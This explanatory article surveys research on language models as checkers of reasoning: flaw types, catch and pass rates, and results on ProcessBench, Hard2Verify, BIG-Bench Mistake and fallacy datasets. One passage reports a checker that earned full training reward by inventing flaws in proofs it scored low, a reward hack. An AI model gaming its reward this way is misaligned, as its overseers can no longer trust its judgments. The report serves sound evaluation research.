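# How well large language models detect logical errors in arguments, and why their checks are often shallow

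## Arguments, flaws and the scoring of checks

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. People use these models to write arguments and, increasingly, to check whether a proof, worked solution or chain of reasons is correct. A model used for checking is called a checker. It reads some arguments written by people and many written by other models.

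Several groups have a use for models that check reasoning. Developers who compare models have thousands of long solutions to grade, and an answer key isn't enough, because a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and a proof may have no final number. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a proof-writing model with the score from a checking model as its reward. *ProofVerifier* (2026) uses a checker to pick the best of several candidate proofs. Referees can run a checker over a manuscript. People who oversee AI systems hope to use checkers on work that has become too hard for humans to judge unaided, which is why Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built a test of error-finding in mathematics.

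Many current checkers are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answers "sugar cube" and then interprets each line of the riddle to fit. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on coffee beans. Writing the extra text takes more computing power when the model is used, and the text can wander or repeat itself, but it lets a checker test a case before giving a verdict.

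### Arguments and what can go wrong in them

An argument consists of premises, steps, and a conclusion that is supposed to follow from them. Proofs and worked solutions are arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes deductive arguments, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion, from those whose premises only make it more likely. A checker is easiest to test on deductive arguments, because their premises either guarantee the conclusion or don't.

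A deductive argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is valid but unsound because its premises are false: every toaster is made of gold, everything made of gold is a time machine, and so every toaster is a time machine.

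A flaw is anything that stops an argument from establishing its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. Another of the encyclopedia's examples goes roughly like this: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives there, and so he is a pope. When he was pope, every sentence in the argument was true, but the reasoning was still bad because it would also have made a pope of a gardener who lived there. Whether the conclusion is true and whether the argument establishes it are therefore separate questions. A checker that answers only the first, easier question can appear for a long time to be answering the second.

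Flaws come in many varieties, and researchers sort them differently. Five kinds are enough for most purposes.

- A false statement. One of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected relies on the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign.
- An invalid inference, where the conclusion of a step does not follow from what precedes it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, give the example of going from a < b and c < d to a − c < b − d. Put a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 5, and the result is 0 < −4.
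- A contradiction, where two parts of the argument cannot both hold. Guo and colleagues mention a proof that relies on a function "everywhere linear yet nowhere differentiable"; every linear function is differentiable, so no such function exists.
- An omission: a premise, a case or a justification that the argument needs and does not contain. An author might divide functions into the always positive, the always zero and the always negative, and forget those that change sign.
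- A true result applied where its conditions fail, as when someone differentiates a function that is continuous but has a corner.

The boundaries between types of flaw are not sharp. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "theorem misapplication" to cover both using a theorem whose conditions fail and using one without verifying its conditions. The two can look identical on the page, but if the conditions do hold, the argument has only an omission that one more sentence would fix, whereas if they fail, no added sentence will fix it.

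Omissions are also the flaws that competent readers disagree about most, because every argument outside a formal system leaves something out. Most arguments exist only in prose, unlike proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" has, on one reading, an unstated premise that all bachelors are unmarried, but no sensible reader would count that omission as a flaw. How much an author may leave out depends on the audience and on how hard the missing piece is to supply.

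Kong and colleagues deal with this by grading the severity of errors. Their experts mark an error as fatal if it breaks the argument as a whole, and as recoverable if a small correction or an added justification would fix it. One of their examples contains both kinds. A model set out to prove that, among all closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It showed that any shortest curve must have constant curvature, and so must be a circle, and concluded that the circle is shortest. It also mixed up a sign convention, which the expert marked as recoverable. The fatal error is that the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. This omission matters because the same pattern of argument can prove something false. For any whole number n greater than 1, n² is larger than n, so n is not the largest whole number. The only candidate left is 1, so 1 is the largest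 whole number. Every step is fine except the last, which assumes without saying so that a largest whole number exists.

### A proof with no false step in it

A smaller example shows the same trouble. The claim is that x² ≥ x for every real number x.

> Suppose x ≥ 1. Multiply both sides by x, which is positive, to get x² ≥ x. Suppose instead that x ≤ 0. A square is never negative, so x² ≥ 0 ≥ x. Hence x² ≥ x for every real x.

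Every line in both cases is correct, but neither case covers the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The claim is false for those numbers. For example, when x = 1/2, the square is 1/4. We will call this the missing-case proof.

Now take another bad proof of the same claim, the slip proof.

> Completing the square gives x² − x = (x − 1/2)² + 1/4. A square is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 1/4. Hence x² ≥ x for every real x.

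The argument has a sign error. Since (x − 1/2)² expands to x² − x + 1/4, the argument should subtract 1/4 instead of adding it. With the correct sign it fails, because (x − 1/2)² − 1/4 is negative whenever x is between 0 and 1.

The two proofs reach the same false conclusion, and the same number is a counterexample to it, but finding their flaws requires very different checks. A checker can catch the slip by redoing the algebra line by line. Every line of the missing-case proof passes that check. To find its flaw, a checker has to ask whether "x ≥ 1" and "x ≤ 0" cover all the real numbers, a question that does not appear in the proof.

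A shallow check bases its verdict on surface features, such as a wrong sum, two sentences that clash or the familiar shape of a textbook fallacy, whereas a deep check bases its verdict on the actual flaw, correctly located and explained. Shallow checks are often right, because many bad arguments contain wrong sums. A shallow check can even reject the missing-case proof by luck, for instance by objecting to the multiplication by x, which is legitimate because x is at least 1 at that step. Trying x = 1/2 is better, because this shows that the claim is false and that the proof must therefore contain a flaw. To identify the flaw, the checker still has to follow 1/2 through the proof and find that neither case applies to it.

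One way to tell luck from understanding is to also test the checker on the argument's valid twin, a version changed as little as possible to make it sound. The missing-case proof becomes valid if "real" is replaced with "integer" throughout. The theorem that n² ≥ n for every integer n is a standard classroom exercise, and the University of Washington's *CSE390D Notes for Monday, 10/7/24* (2024) prove it from the cases n < 0, n = 0 and n > 0. The last case uses the step from n > 0 to n ≥ 1, which holds for integers but not for real numbers. East Carolina University's *Proof by cases* states the general rule that such a proof works as long as the cases cover every possibility. The integer proof meets this condition because there are no integers between 0 and 1. A checker that detects the gap will therefore reject the proof about real numbers and accept the one about integers. If it gives both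 the same verdict, the verdict is based on something other than the gap. Tests of depth often use this comparison.

The twin also shows how a checker can make a mistake by being charitable. Suppose the integer proof treats n ≥ 1 and n ≤ 0 and never mentions that no integer lies between 0 and 1. Most readers will supply that fact without noticing. A checker makes a silent repair when it supplies what an argument lacks and then accepts the argument as if nothing had been missing. This is ordinary charity for the integers, but a checker that does the same for the real numbers, assuming that the remaining case between 0 and 1 works in much the same way, has accepted a false theorem.

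### What a checker may have to deliver

A test of error detection can require as little as a verdict on whether an argument is sound or flawed. It can also require the model to locate the flaw, explain why it is a flaw, and repair it. Each added requirement makes it harder to succeed by chance. Annotators for *MR-GSM8K* (2023), an early test built on school-level word problems, recorded whether each solution was correct, where the first wrong step occurred, and what the correct reasoning for that step would have been, so that a model's explanation could be compared with theirs.

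It can be hard to say where an error is. If step 3 gives x = 2 where it should give x = 3, step 4 may follow validly from step 3 and still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid having to classify such steps by asking only for the earliest error. In *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of Olympiad-level proofs, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) count every step that derives from a mistake as a mistake, and they score three tasks separately: labelling each step, judging the whole proof, and finding the first wrong step. Kong and colleagues object to stopping at the first error because model-written proofs often contain a trivial slip well before the failure that matters, so their experts read on to the first fatal error. Omissions are also hard to locate, because a missing case has no line number. By convention, the error is assigned to the step that needed the missing piece, which is the concluding step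 in both the missing-case proof (the final "hence") and the proof about the circle.

Asking for the reason matters most when the checker itself is being trained. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their checker according to how close its score for a proof came to an expert's. They noticed that the checker could get the full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a flaw and giving the proof the low score it deserved. So they added another model to judge whether the alleged problems exist and whether they justify the score. Kong and colleagues similarly assess reasons when they grade checkers. They count an objection only if it points to the step the expert marked, gives materially the same reason as the expert, and is supported by the text of the proof. They report results for the verdicts alone separately, as "rough" scores.

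A repair is the most demanding of the four, and it can reveal that a checker found the right place but only part of the reason. For the missing-case proof, "add the case 0 < x < 1" is a bad repair because the claim is false in that case. A good repair restricts the claim to the integers or to real numbers outside that interval.

### Catch rate, pass rate and two ways to combine them

Scoring a checker requires both flawed and sound arguments. The flawed ones may contain planted errors, which testers insert on purpose, or natural errors, which the argument's author made unprompted. Pandit and colleagues insist on natural errors because they think planted ones may not resemble the mistakes models make.

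A checker can then fail in two ways. It can accept a flawed argument, which is a missed flaw, or reject a sound one, which is a false alarm. The catch rate, c, is the share of flawed items that it flags. The pass rate, p, is the share of sound items that it accepts. (Papers often speak of true positives and true negatives instead, but they do not agree on which is which. For Pandit and colleagues the "positive" items are the correct ones.) Two averages combine the rates:

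balanced accuracy = (c + p) / 2

balanced F1 = 2cp / (c + p)

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary mean of a checker's accuracy on sound items and its accuracy on flawed items. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two numbers, which is closer to the smaller one when they differ. Balanced F1 differs from the usual machine-learning F1 score, which uses precision (the share of the checker's alarms that are justified) and therefore changes with the mix of sound and flawed items in the test.

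| Checker | Catch rate | Pass rate | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient | 20% | 98% | 59% | 33% |
| Even-handed | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Harsh | 98% | 20% | 59% | 33% |

The lenient checker beats a coin flip on balanced accuracy but does much worse than one on balanced F1. Given 100 flawed arguments and 100 sound ones, it flags 22, of which 20 are flawed, so its alarms deserve attention, unlike a coin's. But it also accepts 178 arguments, 80 of them flawed. Anyone who takes its acceptance to mean that an argument is sound will be wrong 45% of the time, compared with 50% for accepting every argument in the set. The mean used in balanced accuracy rewards the good alarms, while the harmonic mean used in balanced F1 penalizes the nearly worthless approvals.

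Neither average distinguishes a lenient checker from a harsh one, so evaluations need to report the two rates as well. Whether missed flaws or false alarms are worse depends on the use. A referee with enough time can sift through false alarms, but rewarding flawed proofs in training teaches a model to write more of them.

When a checker must also locate the flaw, a flawed item counts as caught only if the location is right, so chance performance is much lower. A checker that flags ten-step solutions by coin toss and then picks a step at random catches 5% of the flawed ones and has a balanced F1 of 9%. Pandit and colleagues nevertheless treat 50% as chance even for finding the first error, though no guesser of this sort could reach it. A balanced F1 of 40% is far above chance for locating an error in a long proof, although it is a poor result for judging only whether an error exists.

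## Finding the first wrong step in a worked solution

Most tests of error-finding in mathematics have the same form. A checker receives a problem and a solution cut into numbered steps. It must reply with the number of the first wrong step, or with −1 if every step is right. One item in ProcessBench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small model's attempt goes roughly like this:

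- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: Therefore cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The expected reply is 2, because the identity in that step has the wrong sign. The correct n is 152, but this solution leads to 28. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, found the error by trying θ = 30°. The cosine of 30° is √3/2 and the cosine of 150° is −√3/2, so the identity can't hold.

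Step 3 is true in itself but builds on a mistake. Steps like this led Zheng and colleagues to score only the first error, which also means annotators don't have to check the rest of the solution.

ProcessBench ignores everything after the first error, even though a later step may correct it. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small checker to estimate, at every step, the chance that sound reasoning breaks and the chance that broken reasoning recovers. When they removed the possibility of recovery, the checker's ProcessBench score fell only from 65.8 to 64.5, as one would expect since the benchmark doesn't count later steps. When the checker steered another model's search for correct answers, the drop was larger, from 72.2% to 68.9%.

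### Models that could fix an error but not find it

In 2023 researchers repeatedly found that models made their answers worse when told to correct their own reasoning. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately to see which was failing. They built a dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, from 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2. It covers five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change places, working out an order from clues ("logical deduction"), arithmetic with several steps, and closing nested brackets correctly ("Dyck languages"). These tasks require patience but no expertise. People labelled four of them and agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was, while a program labelled most of the bracket sequences.

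GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but even with the prompt that worked best for it overall, it correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in only 53% of cases.

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. The model discarded that step, generated new versions until one differed from the original, and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made at most about 11% of the right answers wrong. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct" is a generous description, but being given the location clearly helped. On the shuffled objects task, replacing the first mistake corrected 44% of the wrong answers, while replacing a random step corrected 20%.

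von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the error-finding half of the test to reasoning models. The table sets three of them beside GPT-4. All figures are percentages of cases in which the model named the right step or correctly reported that there was no mistake.

| Task | GPT-4, immediate answer | GPT-4, best of three prompts | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
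|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 64.3 |
| Shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 94.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

von Recum and colleagues compare their models with the first GPT-4 column, and on that comparison logical deduction rose from 40.7% to 82.7%. But those GPT-4 scores come from a prompt that made the model name the faulty step at once, with no room to reason. Tyen and colleagues also tried asking about each step separately, and asking GPT-4 to reason in writing about each step. The second GPT-4 column takes whichever prompt did best. It flatters GPT-4 somewhat, because nobody knows in advance which prompt will suit a task (written reasoning about each step raised the shuffled objects to 90.7% and sank logical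 deduction to 10.3%). Measured against it, the progress on shuffled objects almost disappears and the progress on logical deduction shrinks to 15 points. The gains in arithmetic and brackets remain very large.

Comparing two Qwen models of the same size, only one of which was trained for long reasoning, is a cleaner test of what that training adds. The two score about the same on arithmetic, 76.4% and 76.0%, but on word sorting the reasoning model scores 50.8% and the other 2.8%.

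It is odd that word sorting is the hardest task left, because the bracket sequences are twice as long on average and o3 handles those much better. An example from Tyen and colleagues may help explain why. PaLM 2 has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". In its fourth step it correctly concludes that "credulity" comes before "phone" and "phone" before "ponderosa", but it leaves out "hypochlorite". The missing word returns in the final answer, which is correct. A checker that tests each comparison will find nothing wrong. If many word-sorting mistakes are like this, the task is partly a test of noticing omissions, but one example can't show whether they are.

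### Right answers with wrong steps behind them

ProcessBench moved the task to harder mathematics. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four existing collections, ranging from primary-school word problems (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to two Olympiad-level sets (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models wrote the solutions, so the errors are natural. Another model then split the solutions again into steps of similar size. The researchers drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers from each collection, and gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level training. If the three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only when three annotators gave the same label. This left 3,400 cases.

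The expert annotators could not agree on about 30% of the solutions, which were dropped. This probably makes the benchmark easier than the work it is meant to represent. In a few other cases, under 1%, the annotators approved every step of a solution whose final answer was wrong. Most of these were Olympiad problems.

The labels also showed that, among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error for the primary-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, a correct answer was therefore little indication that the reasoning was sound, at least for the open models of 2024.

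Solutions that reach the right answer can still contain wrong steps, which undermines a popular shortcut for training checkers. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, usually without writing a critique. Human labels for this training are expensive, so one such model, Math-Shepherd, used automatic labels instead. A language model finished each partial solution many times, and the label for the latest step depended on how often the continuations reached the right answer. If half of the right answers on hard problems come from solutions with errors, this method will label many wrong steps as good. Math-Shepherd had a balanced F1 of 31.5 on ProcessBench, while a model of similar size that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5.

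General-purpose models that were simply asked to criticise the solution did better still. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0, GPT-4o 61.9 and QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored highest, at 87.9. Its score also dropped least as the problems got harder, from 93.2 on the primary-school set to 82.4 on Omni-MATH, while GPT-4o's fell from 79.2 to 53.5.

### Hard2Verify

Scores on ProcessBench reached nearly 88 in its first month, leaving the strongest models little room to improve. In October 2025 Pandit and colleagues published a much harder test. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had three of the best models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write solutions. They kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Fifty-two annotators labelled every step, taking an average of 90 minutes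 per solution before review, and found 780 wrong steps. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely sound, so a checker's verdict on one of them changes its pass rate on sound solutions by over two percentage points.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers, and the table below includes six that show the range of results. The first two columns cover single steps, and the last three cover the first error in a solution.

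| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Sound steps passed | First error, catch rate | First error, pass rate | First error, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 94.4% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 94.5% | 49.4% | 78.6% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 88.2% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 97.5% | 26.0% | 81.0% | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 98.2% | 12.0% | 92.9% | 21.3 |
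| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 98.4% | 1.3% | 97.6% | 2.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 here. It located the first error in two of the 158 flawed solutions, a catch rate of 1.3%, because it approved nearly every step. Most of the weaker checkers did the same. From the strongest checkers to the weakest, the pass rate rises towards 100% and the catch rate falls sharply.

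Several things changed between the two benchmarks, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The problems in Hard2Verify are harder, and its solutions come from stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to see. Every checker that Pandit and colleagues examined on this point caught more errors in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote them, than in solutions by the other two. The type of problem also matters. Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, so a checker can solve the problem itself, compare answers, and look for an error only if they differ. About four fifths of the items in Hard2Verify are open-ended, and a proof often has no final answer to compare.

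GPT-5 was better at judging whether a solution contained any error, with a balanced F1 of 89.5, than at finding the first error, where it scored 69.7. Prompting explains part of this gap. When GPT-5 labelled every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first one it marked wrong, its first-error score rose to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points in the same way, though some weaker models scored lower.

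Even so, GPT-5 did not always reject a flawed solution at the right step. The published rates imply that its step labels rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it marked as wrong was the right one in only 107. In more than a quarter of its correct rejections, it first objected at a different step. Some of these may be reasonable disagreements about where an error starts. In the rest, GPT-5 must have either raised a false alarm on an earlier step or missed the error and objected to a later one.

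### Two steps that should have failed

Pandit and colleagues examined the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model from ByteDance that caught 37% of the wrong steps. They found that it kept accepting claims the solution had only partly justified, and they describe two examples.

In a problem from the 2023 Olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution needed two polynomials to be identical so that it could match their coefficients, but it had shown only that they were equal at a single point. Different polynomials can be equal at a point, as x² and x are at x = 1. The human annotators rejected the step for this reason. Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the jump from one point to all points.

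The other example comes from the 2024 shortlist and closely resembles the missing-case proof. Claude Sonnet 4 had to cover every number α that is not an even integer. It wrote α as a whole number m plus a fraction β and treated a case in which m is odd and β is at least 2/3. The annotators noted that the argument skips the case where m is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3. They also found that the solution used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how multiples of a number spread out, without specifying the estimate it needed from the theorem. Seed-OSS-36B judged the step correct.

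Both steps contain correct statements but don't establish everything the proof needs. We cannot tell from the verdict whether the checker missed the gap or filled it in without saying so. Two cases from one mid-sized model are weak evidence about checkers in general, but they fit the overall numbers, which show far more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections.

### Longer thought and majority votes

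Pandit and colleagues tested two ways of using more computing power to check a solution. They let the model think longer, and they ran it several times and combined the verdicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and GPT-5 have settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. Going from low to high raised the step-level balanced F1 of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 and that of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 improved by about 12% of its starting score.

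The researchers took repeated low-effort judgments from gpt-oss-20B and let the majority decide each step, but sixteen votes were hardly better than one. They argue that because each step depends on the ones before it, many rushed readings can't replace a careful one.

Majority voting can also fail for a statistical reason. It removes occasional mistakes, but a lenient checker makes its main mistake, missing a flaw, in most runs. Suppose a checker notices a particular flaw in 30% of its runs, and the runs are independent. A majority of nine runs will flag the flaw only about 10% of the time, which is worse than a single run. If one flag out of nine is enough, the flaw gets flagged 96% of the time, but a sound step that draws a false alarm in 5% of single runs now draws one 37% of the time.

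*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applied the single-flag rule to Hard2Verify. Eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, a small 2026 model, caught about 90% of the wrong steps. As expected, the extra runs also produced more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues had suspected the same effect in 2023, when prompts that called the model more often on each solution led it to wrongly reject more error-free solutions.

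### Is checking easier than solving?

People who hope to supervise strong models with weaker checkers assume that checking is easier than solving. In mathematics it often is, since confirming that a number solves an equation takes less work than finding the number. The advantage is less obvious with a long proof. The ProcessBench annotators only had to find errors, but they hesitated so much over Olympiad problems they didn't know how to solve that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

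Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. For each problem, they used the annotators' labels to compare the share of steps the model got right with the share it graded accurately. The share graded accurately was higher for almost every problem, which they see as a hopeful sign that a checker need not be as strong as the model it checks.

The comparison is a weak test, however. A checker that accepts every step agrees with the annotators only on the steps that are right, so its rate of agreement equals the share of right steps. Another checker exceeds that share if it catches more wrong steps than it rejects right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 can do that while missing more than half of all wrong steps.

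Solving and checking ability seem connected. Models that are better at solving hard problems tend to rank higher as checkers on Hard2Verify, and Kong and colleagues measured the link more directly in July 2026. On 31 problems from doctoral qualifying exams, they compared how well eleven models wrote proofs with how well they judged 91 proofs by others. Proof-writing skill correlated strongly with the catch rate (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings) but hardly at all with balanced F1 (0.21). The best provers caught more flaws, but some also rejected many valid proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort often treated conventional omissions and harmless notation as real errors.

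Smaller models may also be better at checking proofs than their verdicts suggest. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models and two frontier models on human-graded competition proofs. The small models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to 25% less consistent. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a checker can be weaker than the best solver, but below some level of mathematical ability it catches no errors.

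### Scores of 2026 models

Some of these tasks are now close to solved. Several reasoning models exceed 90% on the arithmetic and shuffled-objects tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake. o1-mini came close to solving ProcessBench in 2024, and researchers now use it mostly to compare small trained checkers. Gan and colleagues' score of 65.8 came from a four-billion-parameter model. *GPRM* (2026), a November paper on another trained checker, still lists GPT-4o's 61.9 as a baseline.

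Hard2Verify remains harder for recent models. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports step-level balanced F1 scores from August of 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.4 for the open model GLM-5.2. Opus 4.6 is usually right when it flags a step as wrong, but it misses 37.5% of the wrong steps.

GPT-5.4 scores no higher than the 85.8 that Pandit and colleagues recorded for GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well below the 83.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer models are unlikely to be worse at mathematics. The scores may not be comparable, because two groups ran the tests separately and Naik and colleagues found that accuracy depends on the prompt for every model they tried. Leniency may also explain part of the Gemini result, since Kong and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94% of valid proofs and 51% of invalid ones. On their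 more advanced proofs, where a checker must also give the right reason for rejecting a proof, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1 in July 2026, at 65.1.

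## Naming a fallacy and noticing one

Everyday arguments, such as those in editorials and online threads, are harder to grade than proofs because their premises rarely guarantee the conclusion and there is no answer key. Most research on checking them has therefore focused on fallacies, which are common patterns of bad reasoning that can seem sound.

### Fallacies and argument schemes

*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) follows the traditional division of fallacies into formal and informal. A formal fallacy breaks a rule of logic, whatever the argument is about. "If it has rained, the street is wet; it has rained; so the street is wet" is valid. "If it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it has rained" is a formal fallacy, because a burst pipe could have wet the street. Every argument of this second form is invalid unless something else in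 its content makes it valid.

Whether an argument commits an informal fallacy depends on its content and context. Suppose a student passes every exam while wearing a certain necklace and concludes that the necklace is the cause. Someone else's throat swells every time they eat peanuts, and they conclude that peanuts are the cause. The two arguments have the same form, but the second is reasonable. To tell them apart, you have to know that peanuts can cause allergic reactions and that necklaces don't affect exam results.

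An argument scheme is a reusable pattern of everyday inference, such as concluding that one event causes another because the second regularly follows the first, or that a claim is true because an expert believes it. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued about sixty schemes and attached critical questions to each. For an appeal to an expert, the questions include whether the person is an expert and whether the claim falls within their field. By this everyday standard, an argument is sound if its critical questions have satisfactory answers, though its conclusion could still be false.

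The fallacy called "appeal to authority" uses the same scheme as a good appeal to an expert, so a test without good appeals can't show whether a checker can tell the two apart. On a test with 100 bad appeals to authority and 100 harmless comments that cite nobody, a checker that flags every argument citing a person has a catch rate and a pass rate of 100%. If the testers add 100 good appeals to experts, the same checker flags those too, and its pass rate drops to 50% because it accepts only 100 of the 200 sound items.

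### How researchers collect fallacies

LOGIC, a widely used dataset from 2022, contains 2,449 short examples of thirteen types of fallacy, mostly from quiz and study websites. Every item is a fallacy, so LOGIC can test whether a model names the right type, but it can't test detection on its own, because a model that called every argument fallacious would lose no points. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) tests detection by combining LOGIC with sound items from SNLI, an unrelated dataset of sentence pairs. A model may be able to tell the quiz examples from the SNLI sentences by style alone.

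Models have trouble even naming the fallacies in LOGIC. Papadopulos and colleagues gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the list of thirteen names, and the models chose the right one for 56% to 63% of the test items. The researchers then added short descriptions of each fallacy's typical structure and wording, which a model had extracted from other LOGIC examples. Accuracy rose to between 64% and 73%, as one would expect if naming is largely pattern matching. Explaining a flaw requires more than naming it. For *Flee the Flaw* (2024), researchers annotated 400 LOGIC arguments with the underlying structure of their fallacy, and the language models of the time had great difficulty identifying that structure.

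*CoCoLoFa* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) includes sound comments as well as fallacious ones. Crowd workers were shown a news article and asked to write a comment that committed either a particular fallacy or none, with GPT-4 available to suggest revisions. The dataset has 7,706 comments on 648 articles, and 3,130 of the comments were meant to be free of fallacies. Having people write fallacies to order is cheaper than searching the internet for them, but the labels record what the workers intended to write, which may differ from what they wrote. Small models trained on these comments scored 0.86 (F1) for detecting a fallacy and 0.87 for naming it, so they seemed about equally good at both.

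### Sound arguments that use a fallacy's scheme

*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, September 2026) argues that the detection scores are misleading. Two annotators sorted 183 items from the "no fallacy" classes of four datasets, including CoCoLoFa. Only three items were sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies. Nearly all the CoCoLoFa items were genuine arguments built on other schemes, and 65% of the items from Argotario, a dataset collected through a game, weren't arguments. A checker can label items like these "no fallacy" without judging whether a scheme is used well.

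So Singh and colleagues created the missing items. For each fallacious comment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two new arguments on the same topic, similar in length and casual style. The "matched" argument uses the fallacy's scheme properly, and the "wrong-scheme" argument uses a different scheme. For the comment "A talk-show host says the sea will keep rising, so it will," a matched argument might cite an oceanographer instead, and a wrong-scheme argument might generalise from the readings of several hundred tide gauges. A second model, DeepSeek, filtered out failed attempts, which left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments for CoCoLoFa. The matched arguments resemble valid twins, but Gemini wrote them from scratch so that if a model flagged one as fallacious, wording left over from the original comment couldn't be the reason.

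Their main detector was ModernBERT, a small language model that they trained on CoCoLoFa to output one of eight fallacy names or "none". It raised false alarms on 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own fallacy-free comments and on 58.9% of the matched arguments. Gemini could have written subtle fallacies by mistake, but three annotators who didn't know the detector's results read 56 of the matched CoCoLoFa arguments and judged 53 of them sound by majority vote. ModernBERT had flagged 30 of those 53.

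The wrong-scheme arguments help to rule out another explanation, that machine-written text confuses the detector. The same model wrote them in much the same way, yet ModernBERT gave them the fallacy name belonging to their new scheme 85.9% of the time and the name of the original fallacy 0.4% of the time. For example, it would typically label an argument from tide gauges "hasty generalization" and almost never "appeal to authority". Some of these labels may be correct, since annotators judged only 77.5% of a sample of wrong-scheme arguments sound. The choice of name still clearly follows the scheme, but the scheme doesn't fully determine whether ModernBERT reports a fallacy, since it passed about 41% of the matched arguments.

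The effect also appears in comments that people wrote long before the study, though the evidence is limited. Singh and colleagues found 13 sound arguments that use a fallacy's scheme, three in their random samples and the rest by searching the fallacy-free classes by hand. ModernBERT flagged seven of the 13, compared with 21 of 110 genuine arguments that use other schemes. With only 13 items, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 77%.

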